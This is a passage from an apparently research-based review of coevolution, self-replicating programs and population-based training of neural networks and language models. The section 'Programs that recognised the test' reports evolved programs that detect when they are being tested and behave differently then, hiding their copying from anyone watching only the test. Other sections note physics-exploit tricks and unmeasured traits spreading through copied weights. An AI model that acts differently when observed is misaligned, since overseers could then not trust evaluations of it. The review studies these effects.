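As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them, because each had adapted to a single opponent and most of that adaptation didn't help against others.

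The researchers then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of the human-written warriors, a measure the researchers call *generality*. One evolved warrior beat 80% of them.

This generality is a side effect, since the stated criterion did not include human opponents. It is not very surprising, because a warrior that has to beat all its predecessors faces a growing variety of opponents, which favours general strategies. Generality also rose in the more informative runs, where each new warrior had to beat only the previous winner. But even in those runs, each round's search started from all the earlier winners, so designs that had worked against older opponents could return. The result therefore doesn't establish that one changing opponent is enough to produce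 generality.

### Similar behaviour from different code

The variance in behaviour between the 96 independent runs also fell over the rounds, while the variance in code stayed about the same. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human warriors, and its code by a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. They compare this result to convergent evolution in nature, where insects and mammals evolved eyes independently.

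They caution that the convergence is weak. It doesn't appear in every run and shows up only in statistics over many runs. At the rate they fitted, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of the convergence may follow from the rise in generality, since two warriors that beat almost everyone have almost the same list of scores. An embedding can also reflect features of the text that don't affect a battle, such as comments, so constant variance in the embeddings is only rough evidence that the warriors work in different ways.

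When the researchers increased the history from one previous winner to ten, the number of cycles fell by 77%. A cycle is a set of three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

Past winning warriors in Digital Red Queen never adapt to new ones, so the method is self-play and not coevolution in Zong and colleagues' strict sense. The past winners work more like the memory of Avida's parasites, because they keep old strategies as a threat to new warriors.

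### How coupling fails

*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes an early success of coevolution. In 1990, Daniel Hillis was evolving sorting networks, which put lists of numbers in order, and bred a second population of lists that the networks failed to sort. As the networks improved, the lists became harder, and the results were significantly better than before. Researchers hoped that such races might continue indefinitely, but they soon found several ways in which the races fail to produce progress.

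One is *cycling*, which can occur whenever superiority works as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose robots race in pairs and use one of three styles. Shovers knock over sprinters, bracers withstand shovers, and sprinters outrun bracers. A win counts +1 and a loss −1, while a race between two robots of the same style counts 0. If s, h and b are the shares of sprinters, shovers and bracers in the population, their average scores are:

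Sprinters: b − h

Shovers: s − b

Bracers: h − s

Suppose 60% of the robots are sprinters, 20% are shovers and 20% are bracers. Sprinters then score 0 on average, shovers 0.4 and bracers −0.4, so shovers spread. Once shovers are common, bracers do well, and once bracers are common, sprinters spread again.

If each style's share grows in proportion to its average score, the population never settles. The three scores add up to zero, which keeps the product of the shares, s × h × b, constant. The product starts at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024 but would be 1/27, or about 0.037, in an even mixture, so the population circles around the even mixture without getting closer. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes the same persistent cycling for strictly competitive games in general.

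Each newly common style beats the one before it, so a record of the races looks like steady progress. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) describe such a population as chasing its own tail. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, therefore distinguish local progress against current opponents, historical progress against earlier ones, and global progress against all possible opponents. The racing robots keep making local progress without making any global progress.

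*Disengagement* happens when one population gets too far ahead. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate it with a simple game between two populations of 25 strings, each made of 100 digits that start at zero. A string beats an opponent if it contains more ones. When mutation was equally likely to produce ones and zeros, both populations climbed to 100 ones. The researchers then made mutation favour ones in one population and zeros in the other. The populations improved together at first, then disengaged.

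Once every string in the leading population beats every string in the other, all the leaders have a perfect score and all the losers have zero. Selection can then no longer favour the better members of either population. Only mutation still changes the strings, and in this game it pulls the leaders towards 75 ones and the others towards 25, so even the winning population can get worse.

Populations may also fall into a *mediocre stable state*. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes this as a cycle in which the populations keep adopting the same few solutions, so they appear to compete but neither explore nor improve. The racing robots are in such a state if a fourth style could beat all three of theirs but never appears.

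*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes two related failures. In *overspecialisation*, an individual evolves to beat some of its opponents and neglects the rest, as the Core War warriors did after a single round. In *forgetting*, a population loses the ability to beat an opponent, typically because that opponent has been absent for a while. Forgetting happens because selection stops preserving skills that the current opponents don't require.

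### Keeping opponents useful

The oldest remedy for forgetting and cycling is a *hall of fame*, an archive of past winners that new individuals also have to face. It deliberately provides what Avida's parasites acquired by evolving many functions. But an individual that beats its own ancestors is not necessarily good in general. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon discuss an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano with robot predators and prey. Robots evolved with a hall of fame progressed more steadily against their ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to robots evolved without one.

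Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods of choosing opponents, again with simulated predators and prey. A predator's score was the fraction of the time limit left when it touched the prey, and the prey's score was the fraction of the limit it survived. Each method produced ten champion predators and ten champion prey, and every predator then competed against every prey.

| Method | Opponents during evolution | Average predator score | Average prey score |
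|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random past winners | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | Past winners, with some of the weaker ones removed | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | Past winners from several separate populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | Some current opponents, with the others held back as a test | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The Generalist method keeps 80 parents on each side and no archive. Every 20 generations, it copies ten of them and evolves the copies against ten strong opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents and lets them replace the worst parents only if they do better. This filters out changes that help against the ten opponents used in training but hurt against others. All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved in every phase.

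Even so, the winners had weaknesses that the tests had not removed. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey, but when one prey moved back and forth, the predator spun harmlessly on the spot. Nolfi and Pagliuca tested only this one contest, so the ranking of the methods might differ in others.

Disengagement calls for a different remedy, because an archive of opponents doesn't help individuals that lose to all of them. *Reduced virulence*, which Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge review, makes the stronger population less eager to win. If a parasite wins a fraction x of its contests, its fitness becomes

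f = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v is a setting between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1, more wins always bring more fitness. With v = 0.5, a parasite that wins half its contests has the maximum fitness of 1, and one that wins them all has a fitness of 0, the same as one that never wins. Selection then favours parasites that some hosts can beat, so differences between hosts remain visible. Designers have to choose v in advance, although a later version adjusts it automatically.

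Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's own method acts whenever the gap between the two populations' average scores grows. It replaces some of the best individuals in the leading population with the worst, and some of the worst in the trailing population with the best. Both remedies change the stated criterion so that the strongest competitors no longer have the most offspring. This keeps the two populations competing, but a designer who wants the strongest parasites must find them another way.

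Other remedies aim for a variety of opponents, for instance by spreading the populations over a grid where individuals meet only their neighbours. Variety alone isn't enough, as Benford and Lehre (2025) proved for one game in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*. The game has n stages. At each stage, one player poses one of two challenges and the other responds. The players swap roles if the response is wrong, and whoever holds the responder role after the last stage wins.

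A coevolutionary algorithm very probably finds a perfect strategy for this game after about n² plays, ignoring logarithmic factors. An evolutionary algorithm that tests its players only against random opponents almost certainly needs a number of plays that grows exponentially with n.

Players learn little from random opponents because those opponents rarely exploit their mistakes. Suppose a player has mastered the last 30 stages but makes a mistake just before them. A random opponent takes over as responder, but it wins only if it gives 30 correct responses in a row, which happens about once in a billion games. The player almost never loses because of the mistake, so there is almost no selection against it. An opponent from the same evolving population has often mastered the late stages too and will exploit the mistake.

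### How strongly to couple two populations

In the early 1990s, Kauffman and Sonke Johnsen extended the NK model, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes, to coevolution. In the extended model, called NKCS, each contribution also depends on C genes in each of S other species. In an example from *Models of Extinction*, with C = 1 and S = 4, each gene's contribution also depends on one gene in each of four neighbouring species. Each contribution has 2^(1 + K + C × S) possible values, which the model draws at random.

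A change in one species now alters the fitness landscape of the others. The smallest case has two species with a single gene each, so N = 1, K = 0, C = 1 and S = 1. In this invented example, the blue robots' gene sets their stance and the reds' gene sets how widely they swing their legs:

| Blue stance | Red legs | Blue fitness | Red fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Narrow | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Upright | Wide | 0.3 | 0.9 |
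| Braced | Wide | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Braced | Narrow | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the blue robots are upright and the reds swing narrowly, a wider swing raises the reds' fitness from 0.5 to 0.9. The blues' fitness falls to 0.3, and bracing brings it back to 0.6. Wide swings are then wasteful, so the reds return to narrow ones, and the blues stand up again. Each change raises the fitness of the species that makes it, but after four changes both species are back where they started. If neither species' fitness had depended on the other's behavior, each would have climbed to a single peak and stayed there.

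Species can settle despite coupling, and how much coupling lowers their fitness depends on the other settings. *Sex and Coevolution* (2019) simulated two species for 20,000 generations and averaged 100 runs for each setting. With genomes of 20 genes, stronger coupling significantly lowered the fitness that species reached when C was at least as large as K. When K is high, each landscape has many peaks of similar height, so a species loses less fitness when its partner's changes push it from one peak to another. With 100 genes, stronger coupling always lowered fitness, whatever the value of K. *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020) reports the same threshold at 20 genes and also concludes that longer genomes seem more sensitive to coupling.

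In the Avida experiment, coupling two populations produced more complex hosts. This need not contradict the NKCS prediction, which is about fitness rather than complexity. Avida hosts that performed EQU received no greater reward than their ancestors had, and any that caught a parasite lost 80% of their processor time, so the hosts could well have been both more complex and worse off.

The two systems also differ in how one population changes the other's fitness landscape. NKCS draws the effects at random, so a partner's change moves the peaks in no particular direction. In Avida, the parasites mostly lowered the value of functions that hosts had already used. Zaman and colleagues measured how many parasites could infect hosts with each function and found that the safest functions were increasingly difficult ones as the run went on. NKCS can therefore estimate how much coupling lowers fitness,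 but it provides little evidence about whether coupled populations will acquire new abilities.

A second model of parasites suggests limits on coupling from both sides. In *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, Seoane and Solé (2019) model hosts as strings of ones and zeros that try to predict a longer random string. Every guess uses resources, and every correct guess earns a reward. Longer hosts predict better, but copying them takes more resources. Parasites survive by predicting their hosts and taking part of the reward.

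In this model, hosts can protect themselves by making some of their guesses at random, which makes them harder to predict but less often correct. This benefited hosts only when parasites took an intermediate share of the reward. Parasites that took less died out even when hosts did not defend themselves, and parasites that took more survived even when hosts guessed completely at random.

Even the simplest parasite made the surviving hosts longer on average, but it also made the population collapse in environments where hosts without parasites survived. When the parasites could evolve too, hosts and parasites in some runs kept getting longer with no sign of slowing down. Other runs stagnated for long periods, or spent hundreds of generations with complex hosts and simple parasites. Length is the only kind of complexity in this model, so the steady growth resembles Channon's example of strings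 that keep getting longer and is weaker evidence of new abilities than the evolution of EQU.

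## Programs that must evolve their own reproduction

The algorithm that evolves Core War warriors stores the winners, and a language model writes variants of them. A warrior may copy itself during a battle, but those copies don't become the next generation. Avida's programs do carry their own copying code, but researchers wrote it for the first ancestor. When a program contains the instructions that copy it, mutations can improve or break reproduction like any other trait, and those instructions take up room that other traits could use.

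### Parasites in Tierra

Avida was modeled on Tierra, which Thomas Ray introduced in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray put a handwritten program of 80 instructions, which only copied itself, into a memory with room for about 60,000. Each copy got its own simulated processor. The processors took turns running for short slices of time, and no program could overwrite another's block of memory. The processors occasionally made errors, so the copies varied. Tierra did not score the programs, which competed only for processor time and memory.

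Ray left out the fitness score on purpose. If the simulator copies the programs, its designer also has to specify how they are selected. Ray expected self-copying programs to exploit each other and so create "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of."

One way programs in Tierra could exploit each other was through the jump instruction, which specifies its destination by a short pattern rather than an address. The processor searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern and continues from there. That match may lie in a neighbour's code, so a program that has lost its own copying instructions can still reproduce by running its neighbour's. Such a program is also shorter and quicker to copy, so selection favoured these parasites even though nobody had rewarded parasitism.

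Ray's longer paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports that hosts then evolved immunity and new parasites got around it. Hyper-parasites later used the parasites for their own reproduction and drove them extinct. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, which cheats invaded. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," Ray told the University of Delaware magazine Messenger. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

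### Longer programs that were no more complex

Short programs have an advantage in Tierra because they take less time to copy. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish removed this advantage by giving each program processor time in proportion to its length. During a run of 6 billion instructions, program length grew from 80 to 526 instructions.

To find out whether the longer programs were also more complex, Standish estimated how many of their instructions mattered:

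Complexity = L − log₃₂ W

L is the program's length, and W is the number of programs of that length that behave the same way. The base is 32 because Tierra has 32 instructions. If 20 instructions of an 80-instruction program could be anything, W is 32²⁰ and the complexity is 60. Two programs counted as behaving the same way if they had the same effects when paired with other programs from the run. Counting every equivalent program was impossible, so Standish explored variants up to two mutations away and extrapolated.

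The ancestor had a complexity of about 70, and none of the other 25 kinds of program in the sample exceeded it. One program from the middle of the run was 397 instructions long but had a complexity of only 34. Most of the added length did nothing that the measure could detect. Standish notes that the run was not especially long and that useful functions might take much longer to build up in the unused code. Tierra had unplanned interactions from early on, but in this run they did not lead to growing complexity.

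### Copying programs from random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, did without a handwritten ancestor. They started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Their programming language has only ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing when the computer runs them. In each round, the computer pairs the strings at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program and cuts it in half again. Instructions and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite both itself and its partner. If a program S happens to write itself over its partner F, the outcome is

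S + F → S + S

and both copies can do the same to their next partners. The researchers detected a takeover by how well the population compressed, since many copies of one string compress far better than random bytes.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs, even though the programs were not scored. Takeovers were about as common without mutation. Replicators were rarely present from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted one handwritten replicator. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

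Later work from the same Google group qualifies this. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a single replicator, so they could separate its first appearance from its spread. Interacting programs produced a first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Generating programs at random took 29 million if every byte value was equally likely, but only 450,000 if half of the bytes were instructions. The researchers had to choose that mixture themselves, but the result suggests that interaction is not an unusually good way to find a replicator. Replicators still need interaction to spread, because they spread by overwriting the programs they meet.

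Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes. No replicators arose from random code, even after billions of executions, although planted replicators took over quickly.

### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

These replicators did nothing except reproduce. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, studied whether programs that have to evolve the ability to copy themselves can evolve another ability at the same time. They used 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the instruction set of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. They divided the population into 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n, n² + n or n³. Eighteen of the polynomials were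 linear, ten quadratic and four cubic. The Z80 can't multiply in one instruction, so the evolved solutions to the harder tasks used loops of repeated addition.

A round has five steps:

1. Each program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced by a random value.
2. The computer draws pairs of programs. A program's partner is usually its neighbour in the niche, but with probability 0.05 it comes from anywhere in the population.
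3. The first program of each pair runs alone on three different inputs between 0 and 15. It passes if it gets all three answers right.
4. If it passes, the pair interacts with probability 1 − 0.3k/512, where k is the average number of steps the program took and 512 is the limit. If it fails, the pair interacts with probability 0.3.
5. In an interaction, the computer joins the two programs, runs them as one and cuts the result in half.

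A program that solves its task in 55 steps therefore interacts with probability 0.97, and one that solves it but never stops interacts with probability 0.7.

A correct answer gives a program more opportunities to interact, but it doesn't copy the program. If the program has no working code for copying itself, a neighbour that has such code will eventually overwrite it. A program that can copy itself but can't calculate still gets some opportunities to interact. Programs therefore need to copy themselves to persist, and calculation only helps them, even though the stated criterion is only how correctly and quickly they calculate.

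### How early replicators crowded out solutions

The first replicators to spread used pairs of instructions, one to load two bytes and one to push them into the partner's memory. They had no loop, so copying a whole program took a chain of pairs that filled all 32 bytes. As these replicators spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate, and the number of solved tasks fell.

Later, replicators that used LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, took over. A working LDIR replicator needed only four bytes, which left the other 28 free for calculation. The number of solved tasks recovered and then grew, always after the LDIR replicators had appeared.

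The tasks sped up this change but were not its only cause. LDIR replicators also survive mutation better, and they took over in runs without tasks, only more slowly. The effect of the tasks was clearer when Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Populations then evolved a loop around LDD, an instruction that copies one byte at a time. The LDD replicators consistently took over in runs with tasks, but in runs without tasks they had not fully replaced the early replicators after 10 million rounds. Every pair interacted in the runs without tasks, so a shortage of interactions can't explain the delay.

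A more compact way of copying leaves room in the program for later mutations to produce a correct answer, though it doesn't improve any answer by itself. Descendants that calculate correctly then spread the copying method along with their solution. Selection for calculation thus changed how programs reproduced, even though the two abilities did not have to share any instructions.

### Programs that recognised the test

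The same code runs in the test and in the interaction, so a program normally copies itself during the test too. The computer discards that copy, but making it takes 32 to 46 steps, which lowers the program's chance of interacting by 2 to 3 percentage points.

Programs could distinguish a test from an interaction by the starting value of a register called D, which holds the input in a test but is always zero in an interaction. Inputs range from 0 to 15, so every input except 0 reveals that the program is being tested. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early only if D was not zero. Cicala and colleagues tried eight strengths of the penalty on running time, with 100 runs each, and found this behaviour more often under stronger penalties, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

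Other programs skipped the copying itself. In one that calculates n², the two bytes of the copy instruction, LDIR, normally serve as an address inside a longer instruction, so the processor copies nothing. When D is zero, the program jumps into the middle of that instruction, and the processor reads the two bytes as LDIR.

Cicala and colleagues call this use of D exaptation, because the register that carried the input became a cue for what kind of run it was. The programs still calculated correctly, unlike systems whose behaviour under test hides a failing. But anyone who watched only the test would have concluded that some of them could not reproduce.

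### Migration between tasks

Solutions to the harder polynomials depended on programs moving between niches. Cicala and colleagues compared three migration rates, with 200 runs at each:

- At a rate of 0, no niche solved anything beyond a linear polynomial.
- At 0.05, populations solved the most tasks, including quadratic and cubic ones.
- At 0.5, they solved fewer of the harder tasks.

The reported test statistics imply that runs at 0.05 beat runs at 0 in nearly every possible pairing and beat runs at 0.5 in about 83% of pairings, counting each tie as half a win.

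Small size does not explain why the isolated populations failed. When the researchers gave each task its own population of 524,288 programs, 32 times the size of a niche, evolution solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks. Giving partial credit for answers close to the right one made no significant difference.

Easier tasks seem to have served as stepping stones to harder ones. Cicala and colleagues labelled each program with the last solved niche from which its lineage had received material, and found that programs that solved harder polynomials tended to have the labels of particular easier ones. The labels don't record whether a solution reused any code from that niche, so a separate experiment provides better evidence. The researchers gave whole populations one task at a time and introduced the next when a program solved it. A sequence taken from the lineage records, which began with 2n, n²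 + n and 2n² + n, worked much better on quadratic and cubic tasks than one that began with n, n² and n³.

### The cost of evolving reproduction

Programs solved more of the hard tasks when they did not have to evolve copying at all. In a control experiment, the computer replaced the second program of each interacting pair with an exact copy of the first. Cicala and colleagues ran both versions 2,000 times:

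| Tasks | Runs that solved a task, evolved copying | Runs that solved a task, hard-wired copying |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Large majority | Large majority |
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Evolved copying produced more varied routes to solving the tasks. The lineages that solved a given task had come through the same niche in most runs when copying was hard-wired, but through several different niches when it evolved. The difference persisted at every mutation rate tested, so extra copying errors alone don't explain it. The researchers found no advantage in this variety for solving the tasks.

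The control experiment doesn't isolate the effect of limited space, because hard-wired copying both frees the bytes that copying code would use and prevents copying errors. All programs were also 32 bytes long. Repeating the experiment with longer programs would help test whether space was the main constraint. If it was, the early fall in solved tasks should shrink.

Sharing space also allowed one trait to become part of another. A program that evolved to calculate n³ copies itself during the test, then runs a loop that alternates between its own instructions and the copy's, and stops at an instruction in the copy. The copy has no reproductive value during the test, but the calculation depends on it. A simulation with separate, fixed functions would rule out this kind of unplanned effect.

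Programs that easily evolve faster copying can be less likely to evolve other traits. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, tested a billion random Avida programs of 15 instructions and found 75 that could reproduce. Of these, 62 used a copying method that evolution could easily speed up, and 12 used a slower method that was harder to improve. The researchers then rewarded logic functions for 10,000 generations. At least one function evolved from 26 of the 62 easily improved replicators and from 10 of the 12 slower ones.

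When the populations first spent 1,000 generations evolving only to copy faster, the 26 fell to 7, while the slower type was hardly affected. LaBar and colleagues explain that mutations that sped up copying took over parts of the genome where logic functions could have evolved. In the Google study, by contrast, the replicators that eventually won needed fewer bytes. Whether selection for reproduction helps or hinders new abilities therefore depends on how a program copies itself and on what selection rewards in the meantime.

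### Language models that train their own offspring

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied reproduction in very small language models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. In the main experiments, offspring inherit the text of a program that builds a new neural network and trains it to reproduce that text. A surrounding system runs the program, prompts the trained network and samples its output one byte at a time. This output is the next generation's genome, and sampling errors are its mutations.

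Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, wrote the ancestors, so they could already reproduce, whereas in the random soups reproduction arose from nothing. Each lineage still had to preserve that ability. Hintze measured how many offspring were exact copies, whether the offspring could reproduce, and how much computation each copy took. In one lineage of three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the mutations were fatal.

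In the next experiment, Hintze used a deliberately poor ancestor, with genes that mutations could alter without breaking the program. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A hundred models then competed with equal computing budgets, and after 16 generations 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, one that enlarged the network and one that raised its learning rate.

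An earlier version selected parents by replication speed alone, without checking whether they left working descendants. A mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 parent slots in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Traits that were not under selection also decayed in the other experiments. The networks in one lineage could initially recall 100 facts, but Hintze did not select for recall, and after 300 steps they could recall only 84. Another lineage carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a simulated block catcher. Selection on the catcher's score produced a perfect controller after 107 steps, but it did not act against a mutation in the training code that doubled the computation needed to make a copy.

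Hintze also tried making the weights themselves the genome. Each network produced a program that copied its weights with small random changes. The populations adapted only slightly, and many died out as harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve populations stopped mutating altogether, because nearly all their networks commented out most of the line that changes the weights. Their offspring were perfect copies, safe from harmful mutations but unable to evolve further. Clune, Misevic and colleagues had also seen selection push mutation rates too low in Avida.

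The last test used Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Hintze first trained it to produce a genome, then trained a new network of the same design on text it generated. After training on 2 billion words and word fragments, the offspring copied the genome almost perfectly, but on seven benchmarks it beat chance by only about a third as much as its parent did. Producing the offspring took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, and Hintze measured abilities only in this first generation.

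## Populations of neural networks and language models

When Hintze had a real language model train its own offspring, the offspring lost most of its parent's abilities because it learned only from text that the parent generated. Population-based training avoids this loss because a program outside the networks copies their weights directly. Each copy therefore starts with all the original's abilities, including those that nobody has measured.

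### How a trait spreads with the weights

Each network in the bottom 20% copies one in the top 20% (the exploit step), then slightly changes the hyperparameters (the explore step). Networks can take these steps at different times because each one needs only the others' latest scores, weights and hyperparameters.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested game-playing agents on DeepMind Lab and found that copying only the weights helped somewhat, but copying both weights and hyperparameters worked best.

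An unmeasured trait can spread quickly this way. In a population of 40, the bottom 8 networks each copy one of the top 8, so a top network gets one copy per round on average. Suppose one network has an odd habit stored in its weights, and it and its copies always rank at the top. The number of networks with the habit then grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 in three rounds. Those 8 now make up the whole top group, so all 8 copies in each later round also have the habit, and it reaches all 40 networks after four more rounds. The habit can spread like this without improving the score. Further learning may weaken or erase it in some copies, but the score doesn't ensure that.

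### How early leaders win

Population-based training compares networks while they are still learning, so it can discard a network before its advantage appears. In this invented example, network A has a low learning rate and network B a high one. After t stretches of training, A's accuracy is 70 × (1 − 0.5ᵗ) percent and B's is 90 × (1 − 0.7ᵗ) percent:

| Stretches of training | Network A | Network B |
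|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 59.1% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| 10 | 69.9% | 87.5% |

If the program compares the two after the first, second or third stretch, it overwrites B with A, and the population moves toward 70% instead of 90%. B's high learning rate is lost along with its weights. If that rate was ten times A's, the explore step would need at least 13 increases of 20% to reach it again, and the networks with intermediate rates would have to survive similar comparisons.

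A softer rule for choosing parents helps only in some cases. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a version in which the chance of copying a network is proportional to e raised to its score. With scores of 0.35 and 0.27, the program would choose B 48% of the time, almost at random. If the same scores were written as 35 and 27, it would choose B about once in 3,000 times.

Population-based training tends to lower a network's learning rate too early because doing so usually raises accuracy at once, and this can reduce the network's final accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* reports an average accuracy of 71.7% for learning-rate schedules found by population-based training and 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. The paper's own method reached 76.5%. It adds groups of networks and ranks them by how fast their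 accuracy improves when training continues from their weights, instead of by their current accuracy.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, studied the time between comparisons. They trained 32 agents to control simulated bodies and compared them every million steps. Their baseline was a random search, in which 32 agents with different hyperparameters never copied each other. On a two-legged walking task, population-based training scored 3,822 points after 50 million steps, and the random search scored 3,309. After a billion steps, population-based training had reached only 3,870, while the random search had reached 7,005. The random search finished with a higher score on four of the five tasks.

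Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. Selection keeps lowering the learning rate until no agent can move far from its current solution, and repeated copying makes the agents too similar. This similarity can do harm by itself, since population-based training did worse than independent agents on some tasks even when every agent kept the same fixed hyperparameters.

In one run with a simulated humanoid, progress stopped after 340 million steps. The researchers attribute this to solutions such as running on one leg, which an agent can't give up without first scoring much worse. Running on one leg is a side effect of scoring the humanoid's movement, and early comparisons help to make it permanent.

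Their remedy divides the agents into four groups of eight, which compare agents every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Fast groups can copy both weights and hyperparameters from slower groups, but a slow group copies only weights from a faster one, so it does not inherit learning rates that have fallen too soon. This method scored 9,545 on the walking task and did best on all five.

### Populations of language models

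In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. They trained eight copies of a model with 4 or 9 billion parameters and compared them with eight copies trained independently with the same amount of computing.

Their version replaces networks more cautiously than the original. Different settings can make a language model train much faster or slower, so the program compares the models after equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps. Because the test scores are noisy, a model in the bottom quarter gets new weights only if it trails the best model by a wide margin. If the gap is smaller, the program changes the model's hyperparameters but keeps its weights.

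The population did better on all four sets of tasks. On logic puzzles, the results depended heavily on the initial hyperparameters:

| Method | Average accuracy, well-tuned start | Average accuracy, poor start |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without changes to hyperparameters | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying with changes to hyperparameters | 77.6% | 76.4% |

From a good start, copying mostly helped the weaker models. The model that had done worst in validation scored 77.0%, compared with 73.0% for its independent counterpart, while the best models scored about 78% under both methods. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues trained new independent models with the population's final hyperparameters. These models beat the original independent ones but still did worse than the population, so the gain came from copying weights as well as from better hyperparameters.

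All of these scores measure the ability that selection acted on, not what else spread with the copied weights, and a language model has far more unmeasured abilities than a walking robot. The population could also change a setting that affects how randomly a model picks its words during the test but not how it trains. A model could therefore score higher without having learned anything more.

### Capture the flag

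Selection can also act on the rewards an agent learns from. In the game capture the flag, two teams try to carry each other's flags home. A win comes only at the end of a five-minute match, which is too rare a signal for an agent to learn from. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own *internal rewards*, numbers that set how much it gains or loses from each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018).

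The 30 agents in the population played thousands of matches at once, with and against each other, on randomly generated maps. Each agent learned to maximize its internal rewards, while population-based training copied the agents that were more likely to win and slightly changed the copies' internal rewards. A reward for tagging could therefore spread only if agents that learned from it won more matches.

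Early in training, agents had a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for losing a flag to the other team both doubled. At about the same time, agents defended their home base more often.

The trained agents were better than strong human players. Teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per match than teams of two agents. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and won only 25% of their matches.

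Nobody had programmed the agents' tactics. They learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, as human players do. At one stage of training they also often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they had mostly stopped by the end. Waiting for a flag helps to capture it, so selection probably favored that tactic even if the designers did not foresee it. Following is harder to classify. It may have helped against earlier opponents and lost its value as they improved, or it may have been a habit of agents that won for other reasons.

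Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether accurate tagging helped their agents win. The agents hit their target 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them, the agents won fewer matches, though still more than humans did. Accurate tagging therefore contributed to winning, so selection could favour it directly.

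The agents had also acquired knowledge that was never a training goal. The researchers listed 200 yes-or-no facts about a match, such as whether a teammate was holding the flag, and tested whether a simple statistical model could predict each fact from the agent's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.91 at predicting whether both flags were lying away from their bases. It scored 0.70 when it used the activity of an agent trained only against itself. One neuron was active only when a teammate held the flag.

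This shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Knowing where the flags are is useful, so selection probably favoured at least part of this knowledge. Other facts may be easy to predict only because they tend to accompany useful ones, which would make the agent's knowledge of them a by-product. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by disrupting the neuron for the teammate's flag and checking whether the agent wins less often.

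Zong and colleagues cite OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents (2019) as a case in which agents that competed against each other learned to use tools and to counter their opponents' strategies. These behaviours are side effects in the sense that the designers specified only success at the game. But training rewards any use of a tool that helps one side to win, however surprising. It would also reward a trick that exploits an error in the simulated physics, so such a trick would be a directly selected loophole rather than a by-product.

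### Evolving the tasks as well

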